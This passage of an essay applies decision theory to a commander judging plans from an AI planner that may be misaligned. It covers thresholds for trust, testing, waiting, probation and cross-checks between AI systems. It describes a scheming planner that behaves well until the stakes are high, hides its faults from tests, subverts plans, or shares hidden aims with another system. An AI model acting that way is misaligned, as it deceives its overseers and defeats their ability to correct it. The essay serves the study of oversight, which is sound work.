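With α at 75 percent, a report of 0.55 counts as 0.55, but a report of 0.99 counts as 0.64. If she took the 0.99 at face value, she would order tests even if her own estimate were 2 percent. After the reduction, she orders them only if her own estimate is at least 36 percent. A misaligned system can still push her towards the wrong decision, but its report can't determine the decision alone.

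The region also depends on the stakes. If a correct decision matters more when the patient is sick, the region shifts upwards, so the doctor trusts high reports more and low reports less. By the same reasoning, a commander who fears a surprise attack more than a false alarm should doubt the machine more when it reports that no attack is coming than when it warns of one.

For the three-division march, she can reduce the planner's claim of a 95 percent chance of victory to 64 percent, but she must still march or stay. If her officers have some evidence about the march, the reduced figure may decide whether she marches. If they have none, as is likely when no one understands the plan, she has to trust the planner completely or ignore it. Splitting the plan into stages would give her options between marching and staying, but some plans can't be split.

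### How little alignment can still be useful

An adviser that is probably misaligned can still be useful when there are many possibilities. Suppose the enemy will attack one of ten equally likely sectors, the adviser knows which, and α, the chance that the adviser is aligned, is 20 percent. If a misaligned adviser always lies and names each of the nine wrong sectors equally often, the report is correct 20 percent of the time. Although the report is usually false, it raises the commander's credence in the named sector from 10 to 20 percent. A misaligned adviser can make its reports uninformative by mixing lies and truths only if α is 10 percent or less.

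Dworczak and Smolin call the level above which the adviser helps the *minimal viable alignment*. They prove that it lies between 1/N and 1/2, where N is the number of possible situations. Its place in that range depends on what the adviser knows. In the example it is 1/10, the lowest value possible with ten sectors.

The result has two conditions. The adviser can hold only a finite number of beliefs, and any information that changes the commander's beliefs must be worth something to her. She might meet the second condition if she can move reserves towards a sector in proportion to the danger there, but not if she can only march or stay and has no information of her own, because a small change in her beliefs usually won't change that choice. The theorem shows only that the benefit is greater than zero, and just above the minimum it is very small. A planner she thinks is probably disloyal may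 therefore help her decide where to send patrols, but the theorem doesn't justify carrying out its largest plans.

### Limiting what the system knows and decides

In *Robust Trust* the adviser's knowledge is fixed, and the commander chooses how to respond. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers what a user can restrict before an AI system makes any decisions. The user has many similar choices to make, such as which patients to treat. She can fix how many patients the system treats and limit how much its data reveal about who would benefit. Treatment adds one point for each patient it helps and subtracts one for each it harms.

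Fudenberg and Liang have the user put a weight η on the worst case and the rest on the best case, as in Hurwicz's rule, rather than assign a probability to misalignment. In the worst case, the system is hostile and the hidden links between the data and the patients' needs also turn out as badly as possible.

In the paper's main example, four patients in nine would benefit from treatment, and η, the weight on the worst case, is 5/8. Out of 900 patients, 400 would benefit and 500 would be harmed. Suppose the user gives the system unrestricted data and tells it to treat 400. At best it treats the 400 who would benefit and gains 400 points. At worst it treats 400 who would be harmed and loses 400 points. The weighted result is 3/8 × 400 − 5/8 × 400 = −100, so she should treat no one instead. Treating a different number does not help, because every extra point of best-case gain adds at least a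 point of worst-case loss. With unrestricted data, then, anyone who puts more than half the weight on the worst case should ignore the system.

She can do better by restricting the data. Suppose the restricted data still let the system identify patients who are certain to benefit, but not single out any group in which fewer than a third would benefit. She also limits the system to 150 treatments. At best it gains 150 points. At worst it helps 50 patients and harms 100, for a net loss of 50 points. The weighted result is now +25.

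Restricting the information a system receives works because it affects loyal and hostile systems differently. When treatment usually does harm, a loyal system only has to find the patients who would benefit, while a hostile one has to find those who would not. The user should therefore share information that identifies clear successes and withhold information that identifies clear failures. When treatment usually helps, she should do the reverse.

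A commander might apply this to hundreds of small raids by fixing their number and restricting what the system knows about the targets. But aerial photographs show defended bridges as well as undefended ones, so she may be unable to share one kind of information without the other. Fudenberg and Liang assume that the user can find or construct data with whatever limits she wants. A superhuman planner might also infer what she has withheld. And she can't apply the rule about fixing the number of operations if she is considering a single march by three divisions.

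### Where a cautious user should start

Fudenberg and Liang also find that a cautious user should rely on the system first in the groups where her own judgement is most evenly divided. They compare three age groups in which treatment helps 44, 70 and 10 percent of patients. With equal stakes, the break-even point is 50 percent. As the user puts more weight on the worst case, she stops relying on the system first for the 10 percent group, then the 70 percent group, and last the 44 percent group.

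Restricting the data protects her best near the break-even point. If she withholds everything that distinguishes patients within the 44 percent group, even a hostile system can only choose patients with a 44 percent chance of benefiting. Each treatment then loses about 0.11 points on average. In the 10 percent group, the same precaution still leaves an average loss of 0.8 points per treatment.

*Robust Trust* reaches a similar result, since it requires the least assurance when G and L are equal. Both results are discouraging for the kind of plan Hill and Blair have in mind. AlphaGo's 37th move was valuable because experts would have rejected it, and a commander whose staff firmly reject a plan is far from evenly divided about it. Under these rules she would use the machine mainly to settle close decisions, and would need the strongest assurance before accepting its most original ideas.

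When the stakes are unequal, "evenly divided" means close to the break-even point rather than close to 50 percent. If success gains 40 points and failure loses 400, an action breaks even at a 91 percent chance of success. Fudenberg and Liang extend their ordering to unequal stakes, but they leave out groups whose chance of success lies between one half and the break-even point. With these stakes, that excludes every action with a 50 to 91 percent chance of success, which probably includes many serious military plans.

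### Whether to assume the worst

*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* warns that people often confuse several distinct reasons for assuming the worst about AI. One is that a capable opponent looks for the most damaging move. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) compares learning from an expert who sometimes errs with learning from one who sometimes deceives. Errors slow the learner down but she still reaches the truth eventually, while deception can lead her to false beliefs. A commander who treats a disloyal planner as merely unreliable makes the same mistake as a learner who trusts the deceptive expert.

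Another reason to assume the worst is that we don't know what a misaligned planner would want, which can make any figure for s below 1 a guess. A comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* adds that the worst case is often much easier to think about than realistic cases. That ease is a good reason to prove theorems about the worst case, but it gives a commander no reason to reject a plan.

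Setting s to 1 can lead the commander to give up a large expected gain. Suppose α is 90 percent and the stakes are again 40 and 400. Under the worst-case rule, she refuses. If a misaligned planner would certainly subvert the plan, refusing avoids an expected loss of 4 points. But if s is 0.3, refusing gives up an expected gain of about 27 points. At this α, refusing is right only if s is above about 91 percent. The worst-case rule suits large plans better than small ones because s is usually higher for large plans, and a commander who applied it to every plan would give up many small gains.

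The rule can also overstate L, because a planner with its own aims does not necessarily want the commander to lose. *BaRe-Mem* (2026), which concerns AI agents that consult one another, uses an estimate of the harm from unreliable advice instead of the worst possible harm. Suppose an agent solves 60 percent of problems alone, 80 percent with reliable advice and 50 percent with unreliable advice. Reliable advice adds 20 points and unreliable advice subtracts 10, so the agent should consult others whenever it thinks the chance that the advice is reliable is more than one third. This threshold is below the rule's minimum of one half because unreliable advice does less harm than reliable advice does good. But a misaligned planner's record in minor matters may be a poor guide to the harm it would do when the stakes are high.

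Dworczak and Smolin recommend that users decide in advance how they will respond to an AI system's reports, provided that a human keeps the final say. They also show that a perfectly rational user could get the same guarantee without committing in advance, by working out what each message implies if a misaligned adviser is doing its worst. Deciding in advance is still sensible for real officers, who may lower their standards after seeing an impressive plan.

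Both of Dworczak and Smolin's rules for using the adviser treat α as known. Some uncertainty about α is harmless, because only the commander's average credence matters here too. But she may trust that average no more than she trusted her estimate of s. If she then assumes the worst about α as well, she has to use the lowest value she can't rule out. If that value is zero, she returns to maximin and will refuse any plan whose worst outcome is worse than that of holding the line.

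## What waiting, testing and small trials are worth

Under the rules so far, the commander decides at once, based on what she already believes about the planner. Often she has a day or two to send out patrols, have a second team examine the plan, or give the planner smaller tasks and see how it behaves. Whether she should wait depends on how much she can learn and how much harm the delay would do.

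### The value of an open choice

*Option value* is the value of keeping an irreversible choice open while there is still more to learn. Economists worked out the idea for decisions about nature. A government that clears a forest for farmland cannot get the old forest back, but if it waits, it can still clear the forest later, when people know more about what it is worth. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher pointed out in 1974, as Claude Henry did the same year, that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out this advantage of waiting. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made the same case for business investment in a 1994 book. In a passage reproduced in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, they argue that a firm that invests irreversibly gives up the chance to wait for more information, and should count that loss as part of the cost of investing.

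Even a good project can be worth postponing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, describes a project that costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Investing today is worth 1 on average. An investor who waits until she knows the return will invest only if it is 4, so she gains 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. She should wait unless the delay destroys more than a third of the project's value.

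### What a test is worth

In the earlier example, the plan gains 40 points if it is honest and loses 400 if it is subverted. Refusing is worth 0, and the probability of subversion, p, is 15 percent. Executing the plan today is worth −26 on average, so a commander who must decide today should refuse.

Now suppose her staff can test the plan by tomorrow. The test catches 80 percent of subverted plans, but it also wrongly rejects 10 percent of honest ones, and the day's delay cuts the gain from an honest plan to 30. Out of 1,000 such plans, 850 are honest and 150 are subverted. The test passes 765 of the honest plans and 30 of the subverted ones. If she executes only the plans that pass, the average result is

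(765 × 30 − 30 × 400) / 1,000 ≈ +11

She should wait for the test. If the plan passes, her credence that it is subverted falls to 30/795, just under 4 percent. That is below the threshold, which the delay has lowered from about 9 percent to 7 percent.

The result depends mostly on how many subverted plans the test misses. The 765 honest plans gain 22,950 points between them, enough to offset 57 disasters. So the test has to catch at least 93 of the 150 subverted plans, or about 62 percent, for waiting to be better than refusing. It can be much worse at recognising honest plans. If it catches 80 percent of the subverted plans, it could wrongly reject half of the honest ones and testing would still be slightly better than refusing. The delay could also reduce the gain more than it does here, since the gain per honest plan would have to fall to about 16 points before she should refuse without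 testing.

The catch rate is also harder to establish than the rate at which the test rejects sound plans. The staff can measure the latter by trying the test on plans they wrote themselves. To estimate the catch rate, they can plant faults in other plans and count how many the test finds, but a superhuman planner may hide its faults where officers would not think to plant them. If the true catch rate is 50 percent instead of 80, waiting for the test and following its result is worth −7, and the commander would do better to refuse at once.

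### How learning differs from waiting

In this example the whole benefit of waiting comes from the test. When p is lower, waiting also has a drawback, because the commander postpones a plan that was already worth executing. Traeger separates the two effects by comparing three ways of not acting today. The decision maker can abandon the project, postpone it and decide tomorrow using only what she knows now, or postpone it and decide tomorrow using what she has learned. The difference in value between the last two is the value of learning, which Arrow, Fisher and Henry had in mind. Economists call it *quasi-option value*, and it is never negative, because she can ignore what she learns. Dixit and Pindyck measured the *net* value of waiting, which is how much better she does when she can postpone and learn than when she must choose now or never.

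Suppose p is 5 percent and the other figures stay the same. Executing today is worth 18 points, executing tomorrow without a test is worth 8.5, and testing first is worth 21.7. The value of learning is therefore about 13 points, but the net value of waiting is only about 4, because delay loses 9.5. An officer who cited the 13 points to argue for the test would exaggerate the case for waiting.

| Credence p | Execute today | Execute tomorrow, untested | Test, then execute if it passes | Best choice |
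|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26.8 | 17.1 | 23.8 | Execute today |
| 5% | 18.0 | 8.5 | 21.7 | Test |
| 15% | −26.0 | −34.5 | 11.0 | Test |
| 30% | −92.0 | −99.0 | −5.1 | Refuse |

The single threshold of 9 percent has become two, as it did for Pauker and Kassirer's doctor. With the test, an honest plan brings in 90 percent of 30 points, or 27, and a subverted one costs 20 percent of 400, or 80. The commander is indifferent between executing today and testing when

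40(1 − p) − 400p = 27(1 − p) − 80p

which gives p of about 3.9 percent. She is indifferent between testing and refusing when 27(1 − p) = 80p, or p of about 25 percent. Below the lower figure she is confident enough that a day's delay costs more than the test could save. Above the upper one she is so suspicious that even a pass would not reassure her. Between them she should test, including in some cases where she would have executed the plan if she had been forced to choose.

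### When delay teaches nothing

According to the OECD's account of quasi-option value, a decision maker gains nothing from delay if it cannot resolve her ignorance. Suppose p is 8 percent. Executing today is worth about +5. If the commander waits a day and learns nothing, the gain from an honest plan falls from 40 to 30, executing is worth about −4, and she has to refuse a plan she should have accepted. The enemy may also use the extra day.

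This is easy to forget because the best-known result about waiting makes it look valuable. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) studies a firm that can choose when to make an irreversible investment while its costs and benefits change unpredictably. In the paper's simulations, with reasonable figures, the firm does best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. If the commander applied this rule and required an expected gain twice the expected loss, her threshold would fall from about 9 percent to under 5 percent.

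But the firm learns just by waiting, because it can watch prices move. A commander can learn about the weather or the enemy's deployment the same way, but not about the planner's aims, which will look the same tomorrow unless someone acts today to reveal them. The factor of two is therefore no guide to how long she should wait when her doubt is about the planner. Option value may also be less decisive in practice than in theory. The OECD describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that option value justified saving more forest but mattered considerably less than valuing the forest properly. The commander may likewise gain more from a better estimate of what would be lost by refusing than from another day's thought about the plan.

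Refusal can be irreversible too. With climate change, the OECD chapter notes, a government that delays avoids spending money it cannot recover, but allows warming it cannot reverse. The commander at the fortified line has the same problem, since the route may close or the attack may come before she has her answer. Suppose there is an even chance that by tomorrow the march will be impossible. If holding the line is worth 0, the value of waiting for the test falls by half, from 11 to about 5.5, and she should still wait. If holding the line means a defeat worth −60, the comparison changes:

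| Choice at p = 15%, refusal worth −60 | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Refuse | −60 |
| Execute today | −26 |
| Test, if the march is certain to remain possible | −1 |
| Test, with an even chance that the march becomes impossible | −31 |

In the last case she should execute the plan today without testing it, even though the test is a good one. When the default is a disaster, waiting risks losing the opportunity to act. Officers tend to think of delay as the cautious course, but it is cautious only when the default is safe.

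### What a good record shows

If the commander has weeks instead of a day, she can give the planner small tasks first and trust it with larger ones if it does well. People do this with new colleagues, and it usually works, but it works less well against someone who knows the small tasks are a test.

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyses whether to trust someone whose motives are unknown and who can show reliability only by his actions. A person becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so an enemy also wants to give accurate information for a while. The enemy gives good advice while the stakes are low, then chooses to "cash in" his reputation by betraying the person who trusts him once the stakes are high enough to justify losing that trust. Garbo, the British double agent, won the confidence of German intelligence with true reports.

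If the commander thinks a misaligned planner is as likely as an aligned one to behave well in a small exercise, good conduct in it should not change her credence that her planner is misaligned. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio of that conduct is 1. Suppose she thinks that 10 percent of planners like hers are misaligned, and she gives 1,000 of them a small exercise. If all of them do it honestly, 1,000 planners pass, 100 of them misaligned, and her credence is still 10 percent. It would still be 10 percent after a hundred such exercises.

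Good conduct is informative only to the extent that an enemy might have failed to produce it:

| Chance that a misaligned planner behaves well in each exercise | Credence after 10 good exercises | Credence after 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 95% | 6.2% | 0.07% |
| 99% | 9.1% | 3.9% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The upper rows describe a planner that is clumsy or does not know it should hide its objectives. Even if it slips in only one exercise in twenty, a long series is enough to expose it. The bottom row describes a planner that understands its position and has a better opportunity to wait for. The commander can't tell from a spotless record which row applies, because a patient planner with hidden objectives would produce the same record as a loyal one.

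The record shows that the planner is competent, but this can mislead her if she treats it as evidence of loyalty. A hundred successful plans are a good reason to raise G, the gain from an honest plan, but also to raise L, because a planner that can reliably win battles could probably also reliably lose one if that served a hidden objective.

### Betrayal that looks like bad luck

The enemy in Sobel's model has to choose when to betray because betrayal exposes him, but in war it may not. Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* extends the model to financial advisers whose information is imperfect. An honest adviser is sometimes wrong too, so investors can't be certain that a false tip was a lie, and a dishonest adviser can mislead them repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

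Suppose an honest planner's plans fail 20 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, and a misaligned planner also guarantees the failure of one plan in ten. The misaligned planner's plans fail 28 percent of the time. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds of misalignment by 28/20, or 1.4, and each success multiplies them by 72/80, or 0.9. If the commander initially puts the probability of misalignment at 10 percent and then sees three of ten plans fail, her estimate rises to about 13 percent. She would need to see many more plans to tell a misaligned planner from an unlucky honest one. Benabou and Laroque conclude that where truthfulness is hard to verify, reputation may not be enough, and rules may have to restrict what insiders can gain by trading. The military counterpart would be to limit what a planner can gain from any plan it proposes, for example by never accepting one that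 puts troops around its own data centre.

### How probation can silence a loyal planner

Probation can also spoil the advice of a planner that shares the commander's goals. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) examines an adviser who has exactly the same goals as the decision maker but is suspected of a bias in one direction. In military terms, suppose an attack is as likely to succeed as to fail, and the adviser's information about it is right 80 percent of the time. An aligned adviser reports its information truthfully, while a biased one always recommends attacking.

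The commander can believe a recommendation to hold, because only an aligned adviser ever makes one. The effect of a recommendation to attack depends on how much she trusts the adviser. If she were certain that it was aligned, the recommendation would raise her estimate of the chance of success from 50 to 80 percent. If she is 90 percent sure, her estimate rises to about 75 percent, and if she is only 50 percent sure, to 60 percent.

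This gives a loyal adviser a reason to protect its reputation. Morris shows that, as long as advice carries any information, recommending the suspect option lowers the adviser's standing even when the recommendation turns out to be right, because biased advisers recommend it more often. A loyal adviser that cares enough about later decisions will start recommending the safe option against its own evidence. If it cares a great deal, its advice today conveys no information. Morris adds that reputation also makes biased advisers behave better and helps the decision maker identify them, and any of these effects can be the largest.

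An AI planner arouses suspicion when it proposes a strange plan. If officers rate the system lower whenever they can't follow its plan, loyal and disloyal systems that want to stay in use both have a reason to propose conventional plans. The officers would then learn little about whether the system is loyal, and they would lose the original ideas they wanted from it. This incentive applies only if the system cares about its future influence, and some planners may not. But training on officers' approval could teach even those planners to avoid unusual plans.

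### Starting small

A natural reply is to raise the stakes gradually, so that a hostile AI never gets a sudden opportunity worth waiting for. Economists have found much to recommend this. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) reports in its survey of earlier work that Joel Watson showed two partners who are unsure of each other can build lasting cooperation by starting with small stakes, if both prefer to cooperate. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson found that starting small gave the best results in a game played twice, and confirmed this in an experiment. In a later experiment, people who could set the stakes themselves chose to start small.

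The model of Atakan and colleagues shows how slowly trust can grow. In it, an adviser passes information to a decision maker who may secretly want something else. The commander has the reverse problem, because the adviser is the one who may have hidden goals, so the model's figures do not carry over. But the reason for hiding is the same, since a biased party behaves well now in order to profit later.

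In one worked example, a decision maker who is 90 percent likely to have a large bias faces ten decisions, and the stakes quadruple from each decision to the next. A biased decision maker behaves perfectly in the first six, so good conduct reveals nothing and the adviser's credence that she is unbiased stays at 10 percent. Those six decisions together carry about 0.4 percent of the total stakes. A biased decision maker sometimes misbehaves in the next three, so if the adviser still sees no misconduct, the credence rises to 12.5, then 25, then 50 percent. The adviser therefore faces even odds of betrayal in the last decision, which carries three quarters of the total stakes.

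Starting small is still worthwhile in their model, because the adviser gets good decisions from a biased partner for most of the relationship. A commander might value a planner for the same reason. If a misaligned system plans a hundred minor operations honestly while it waits for a major one, she still gets a hundred good plans. But she would be wrong to treat them as grounds for trusting the hundred-and-first, especially if that plan could lose the war.

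### Trying part of the plan

The same reasoning applies within a single plan. Suppose the commander sends one division first and the other two a day later. If the plan is subverted and goes wrong while only one division is exposed, she loses 100 points and stops. If it goes wrong after all three have left, she loses 400. An honest plan gains 30 because of the delay, and p is again 15 percent. Let r be the chance that a subverted plan goes wrong at the first stage. The staged march is then worth

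0.85 × 30 − 0.15 × (100r + 400(1 − r)) = −34.5 + 45r

This is better than refusing only if r is above about 77 percent. Even if every subverted plan failed at the first stage, the trial would be worth 10.5, slightly less than the test.

A planner that wants to do harm has little reason to make r so high. If its gain is proportional to her losses, striking one division gets it a quarter of what it would get by waiting for the other three. It would strike early only if it thought the chance of her sending the rest was below one in four. A small trial followed at once by the full operation is therefore a poor way to expose a hostile planner. The trial would reveal more if the planner believed the first stage was the whole operation, but that is hard to arrange when the planner wrote the plan.

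So the commander has to ask two separate questions about each stage, whether she can take it back and whether an honest plan and a subverted one would turn out differently. For the three-division march the answers might be these:

| Stage | Can she reverse it? | What can it reveal? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the roads and the fuel | Yes | Little, since a subverted plan would probably get these right |
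| Sending patrols to places the planner reports as empty | Yes, apart from any losses | A good deal, if the planner could not predict where they would look |
| Moving one division | Only until the enemy occupies its trenches | Little, if the planner is waiting for the other two |
| Committing all three divisions | No | Perhaps everything, but too late to help |

A reversible stage needs much less justification than an irreversible one. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”*, find that a firm which can fully undo an investment should make it as soon as the returns cover the cost of tying up the money. It doesn't need to wait for higher returns, because investing rules out no other options. In the same way, the commander can order the patrols without first settling how far she trusts the planner. Few military moves are fully reversible, though. According to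 the OECD chapter, a forest that regrows after clearing may look the same but differ ecologically. Similarly, troops who return to a trench line may find it shelled, and the enemy will have seen them leave.

Patrols are a better test than the one-division trial because the staff choose where to look. If the planner sets the order of the stages, it can put the harmless ones first and arrange for anything revealing to happen after the divisions have left. The commander should therefore have her own officers divide the plan into stages and move up whatever would expose a dishonest planner. But some plans, such as a march that depends on surprise, may fail if patrols appear on the route the day before, and then the loss from testing includes part of G.

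### Comparing independent AI planners

Other AI systems may be the most promising source of quick information. Hill and Blair propose two checks modelled on field artillery. In *calibration by consensus*, several independently developed AI systems work on the same problem, and officers trust a recommendation more if the systems converge on it, just as a battery fires only when separately calculated firing data agree within a set tolerance. In *calibration by disagreement*, conflicting answers lead officers to look for a bias or an error in the data, much as gunners correct their aim by measuring how far the first shells missed. Only recommendations that pass both checks would reach the commander. The systems would compare answers at machine speed, so she would lose little or none of G while she waited.

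Suppose p is 15 percent as before, and a second, unrelated system is given the same problem. If the first system's plan is honest, the second proposes the same march 60 percent of the time. If the plan is subverted, the second proposes it, say, 5 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 plans, the second system then agrees with 510 honest ones and 7 or 8 subverted ones. After an agreement, the commander's credence that the plan is subverted is about 1.5 percent, far below the 9 percent threshold. This is a better test than the one that took a day. It doesn't require the second system to be loyal, because two planners with different hidden objectives would seldom choose the same harmful plan.

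Shared faults undo much of this. Two systems may have learned from the same data, or their developers may have trained them in the same way and given both the same undisclosed aim. A second system that shares the fault would agree with a subverted plan as readily as an honest system agrees with an honest one:

| Chance that the second system shares the fault | Credence in subversion after they agree |
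|---|---|
| 0% | 1.5% |
| 25% | 5.2% |
| 50% | 8.7% |
| 60% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 15% |

At 60 percent the commander should refuse a plan on which both machines agree, and at 100 percent she learns nothing from their agreement, though it may well make her staff more confident. Adding more systems does not solve the problem. If each of three systems has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and the causes are independent, all three are misaligned one time in a thousand. But if 8 of those 10 percentage points come from a shared training method, all of the systems are misaligned at least 8 percent of the time, whether there are three or thirty.

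Hill and Blair suggest using systems with different algorithms or training data, which should help, but they don't estimate how independent such systems would be. Who made a system is a poor guide to its independence, because two rival companies may have used much the same methods, while one developer could deliberately train two systems differently. The systems should also be unable to communicate or predict each other's answers.

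The comparison with artillery is weakest for original plans. A firing problem has one correct answer, so two competent calculations should match. But a campaign may have many good plans, and two honest planners may well choose different ones. If an honest plan has a 10 percent chance of a match, the check blocks nine in ten such plans, and those that pass will tend to be ones any capable system would have found. A commander can reduce this problem by asking the second system to look for flaws in the first one's plan instead of writing its own. That review is then a test like the one above, and its catch rate must be high enough to justify relying on it.

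Disagreement between AI systems is also harder to use than a missed shot, because a gunner can see where the shell landed. When two systems disagree about the march, the officers know that at least one is wrong or has planned for a different goal, but they may be no better able to judge the dispute than they were to judge the plan. Disagreement helps most when it is about something people can check. If one system reports a bridge intact and the other reports it destroyed, a patrol can go and look.

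## How an opponent can exploit hesitation or haste

In the examples so far, the enemy attacks in two days whatever the commander does. A real enemy watches how she makes decisions and adapts. If he learns that her staff take a day to review each plan from the AI system, he can act within that day. He can also plant false information that leads her to refuse a good plan or accept a bad one. He can do all this without access to the AI system if he has some idea of how she decides whether to trust it.

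### Acting before the review ends

Officers often describe war as a contest between decision cycles. In the best-known version, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), the faster side has an advantage because the slower side keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) points out that direct human control gives up the speed that made AI attractive to armies. It proposes that people command AI systems as they command subordinates, by delegating authority over local decisions. Delegation saves time because nobody checks each decision, so it suits a planner whose loyalty is not in doubt.

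Suppose p is 6 percent, with the stakes again at 40 and 400 and refusing worth 0. Executing the plan at once is worth 13.6 points on average. Running the one-day test described earlier is worth about 20.6, so the commander should test. But if the enemy blocks the route during that day, she gets nothing from an honest plan. If the chance of a block is above about 34 percent, she should execute at once.

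An enemy who knows how long the review takes can use that time to block the route. If the review always takes 24 hours and he needs 12 to move troops across the route, he can block every march whose preparations he detects in time. If he would rather face an untested plan, he can bluff by convincing the commander that a block is likely, so that she skips the review.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) suggests that this fear may speed up delegation more than advances in AI do. People slow cyber operations down because they have to decide what they want and what they are willing to risk. An organisation that expects its adversary to hand such decisions to machines may do the same, whether or not the machines are ready. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that under this pressure an officer's approval could become a reflexive click on "accept". The commander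 would still have the final say, but her p would no longer affect her decision.

### Spreading doubt about the planner

An enemy who fears the plan can try to stop it without fighting, by making the commander distrust the AI that made it. With these stakes, she should refuse the plan if her credence that the AI has hidden objectives is above about 9 percent. If a forged document or a planted rumour raises that credence from 6 to 10 percent, she refuses and gives up the 13.6 points.

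He can do this only if she takes the forgery for evidence. To push her over the threshold, she must think such a report is at least 1.6 times as likely if the plan is subverted as if it is honest. Suppose her staff would find real traces of a subverted plan 20 percent of the time. If she thinks the enemy plants a false report half the time, whether or not the plan is subverted, she should expect a report in 60 percent of subverted cases and 50 percent of honest ones. That likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises her credence that the plan is subverted to only about 7 percent, so she should still march. With the same 20 percent chance of finding real traces, she should march despite a report whenever she puts the chance of a planted one above about 26 percent.

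The drawback of this defence is that if she expects forgeries, she must also discount a genuine warning that looks like one, which benefits a misaligned planner. Such doubts can last for years, as they did when CIA officers argued over whether the Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko was a plant.

She can also ask why the enemy would want to discredit the planner. If he knew it was working against her, he would keep quiet and let her go on using it. His attack on its reputation may therefore be a sign that it serves her well, but only if he knows more about it than she does, which he often won't.

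An opponent can also cause doubt by interfering with equipment. The security analyst Rondeaux writes in *The Algorithmic Fog of War* that when Ukraine's command software is disrupted, officers must quickly decide whether the cause is a technical fault, jamming or corrupted data. Before Russia's offensive near Kharkiv in May 2024, the 92nd Assault Brigade reported that its Starlink satellite connection was becoming intermittent, and its soldiers fell back on text messages. Jammed or false data may cause an AI planner with no hidden objectives to produce strange plans, and officers who already suspect the planner could blame it instead of the enemy. This danger is still an inference, because Rondeaux doesn't describe an enemy who set out to make officers distrust an AI planner.

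An opponent can also exploit a planner's reliance on its data. In "Deficiency Agent", a short story by Andrew Liptak that Rondeaux discusses, a child pulls a wagon full of old mobile phones down a street. The navigation system mistakes their signals for a crowd and sends a convoy down another road, where militants are waiting. The system has no hidden objective, so the possibility of such tricks lowers G but does not change p.

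### Making refusal look disastrous

An enemy who wants the commander to take a reckless risk can threaten her line, because her threshold rises when refusing looks worse. Suppose p is 20 percent. Executing the plan is then worth −48 points on average, while holding the line is worth 0. The enemy lights extra campfires, moves the same trucks back and forth and lets her intercept false orders for an assault, until she believes that holding the line is worth −60 points. This raises her threshold from 9 to 23 percent, which is above p, so she executes the plan to avoid a defeat she did not actually face.

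A misaligned planner could also mislead the commander about the default, but she could then ask her own officers for a second estimate. A feint deceives the officers as well, and it may deceive an honest planner, which would then report in good faith that the line will break. If it does, the two estimates will agree because both rest on what the enemy chose to show, and she will learn little from their agreement.

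The enemy can also use the trick in reverse, by keeping his front quiet or hinting at a truce. If she comes to think that holding the line is worth more than 13.6 points, she will refuse the plan she should have executed at 6 percent. This achieves as much as the rumour about the planner would have, and it gives her no reason to look for a forgery.

### Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack

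Commanders on both sides may worry about being too slow. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether two sides that prefer peace could frighten each other into war. In the version reprinted in *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would be happy for the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

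Schelling found that the danger between two calculating players does not grow with each layer of suspicion. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, suffering one −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. Each side also has some known chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality or by accident. If that chance is 20 percent for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. If it is 80 percent for both, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The switch comes at 50 percent. Below that, each side can see that the other has no good reason to strike first, so the fear of being feared does not add to the danger.

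Suspicion builds on itself when people act out of nervousness or rely on a warning system that makes mistakes. A radar crew can mistake a seagull for a bomber or dismiss a real bomber as a seagull, and with the same equipment it can reduce one error only by making more of the other. A side that fears attack demands less evidence before it retaliates. It is then more likely to attack by mistake, which gives the other side more to fear.

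Suppose each side has a 2 percent chance of attacking by mistake when it feels safe, and that chance rises by half a percentage point for every point of danger it sees from the other. Both end up at 4 percent. If the chance rises by nine tenths of a point instead, both end up at 20 percent. Schelling notes that the process can level off, as it does here, or keep rising, depending on how strongly each side reacts.

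A commander who fears a surprise attack may shorten the review of her AI's plans for striking first, much as the radar crew may lower its standard of evidence. She is then more likely to launch an attack that serves the AI's hidden objective, and a rival who knows this has reason to shorten his own review. Schelling also cites work by Arthur Lee Burns on a third party who provokes a war between two others with an act that either might have committed. An AI planner that stood to gain from a war could do the same from inside one side's headquarters.

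### A race in which caution costs time

In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how careful to be, rather than whether to attack as Schelling's players do. Each team draws a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

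A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. When e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how skilled anyone is, including themselves. If one of n teams cuts its safety by a small amount, it raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But it also makes its AI riskier in the one race in n that it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

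s = μ/(e × n)

With two teams, full enmity and μ (the importance of skill relative to cutting corners) equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and disaster follows half the time. If μ is 2, skill matters more than cutting corners, so both teams choose complete safety. With five teams and the same μ, the risk of disaster rises to 60 percent.

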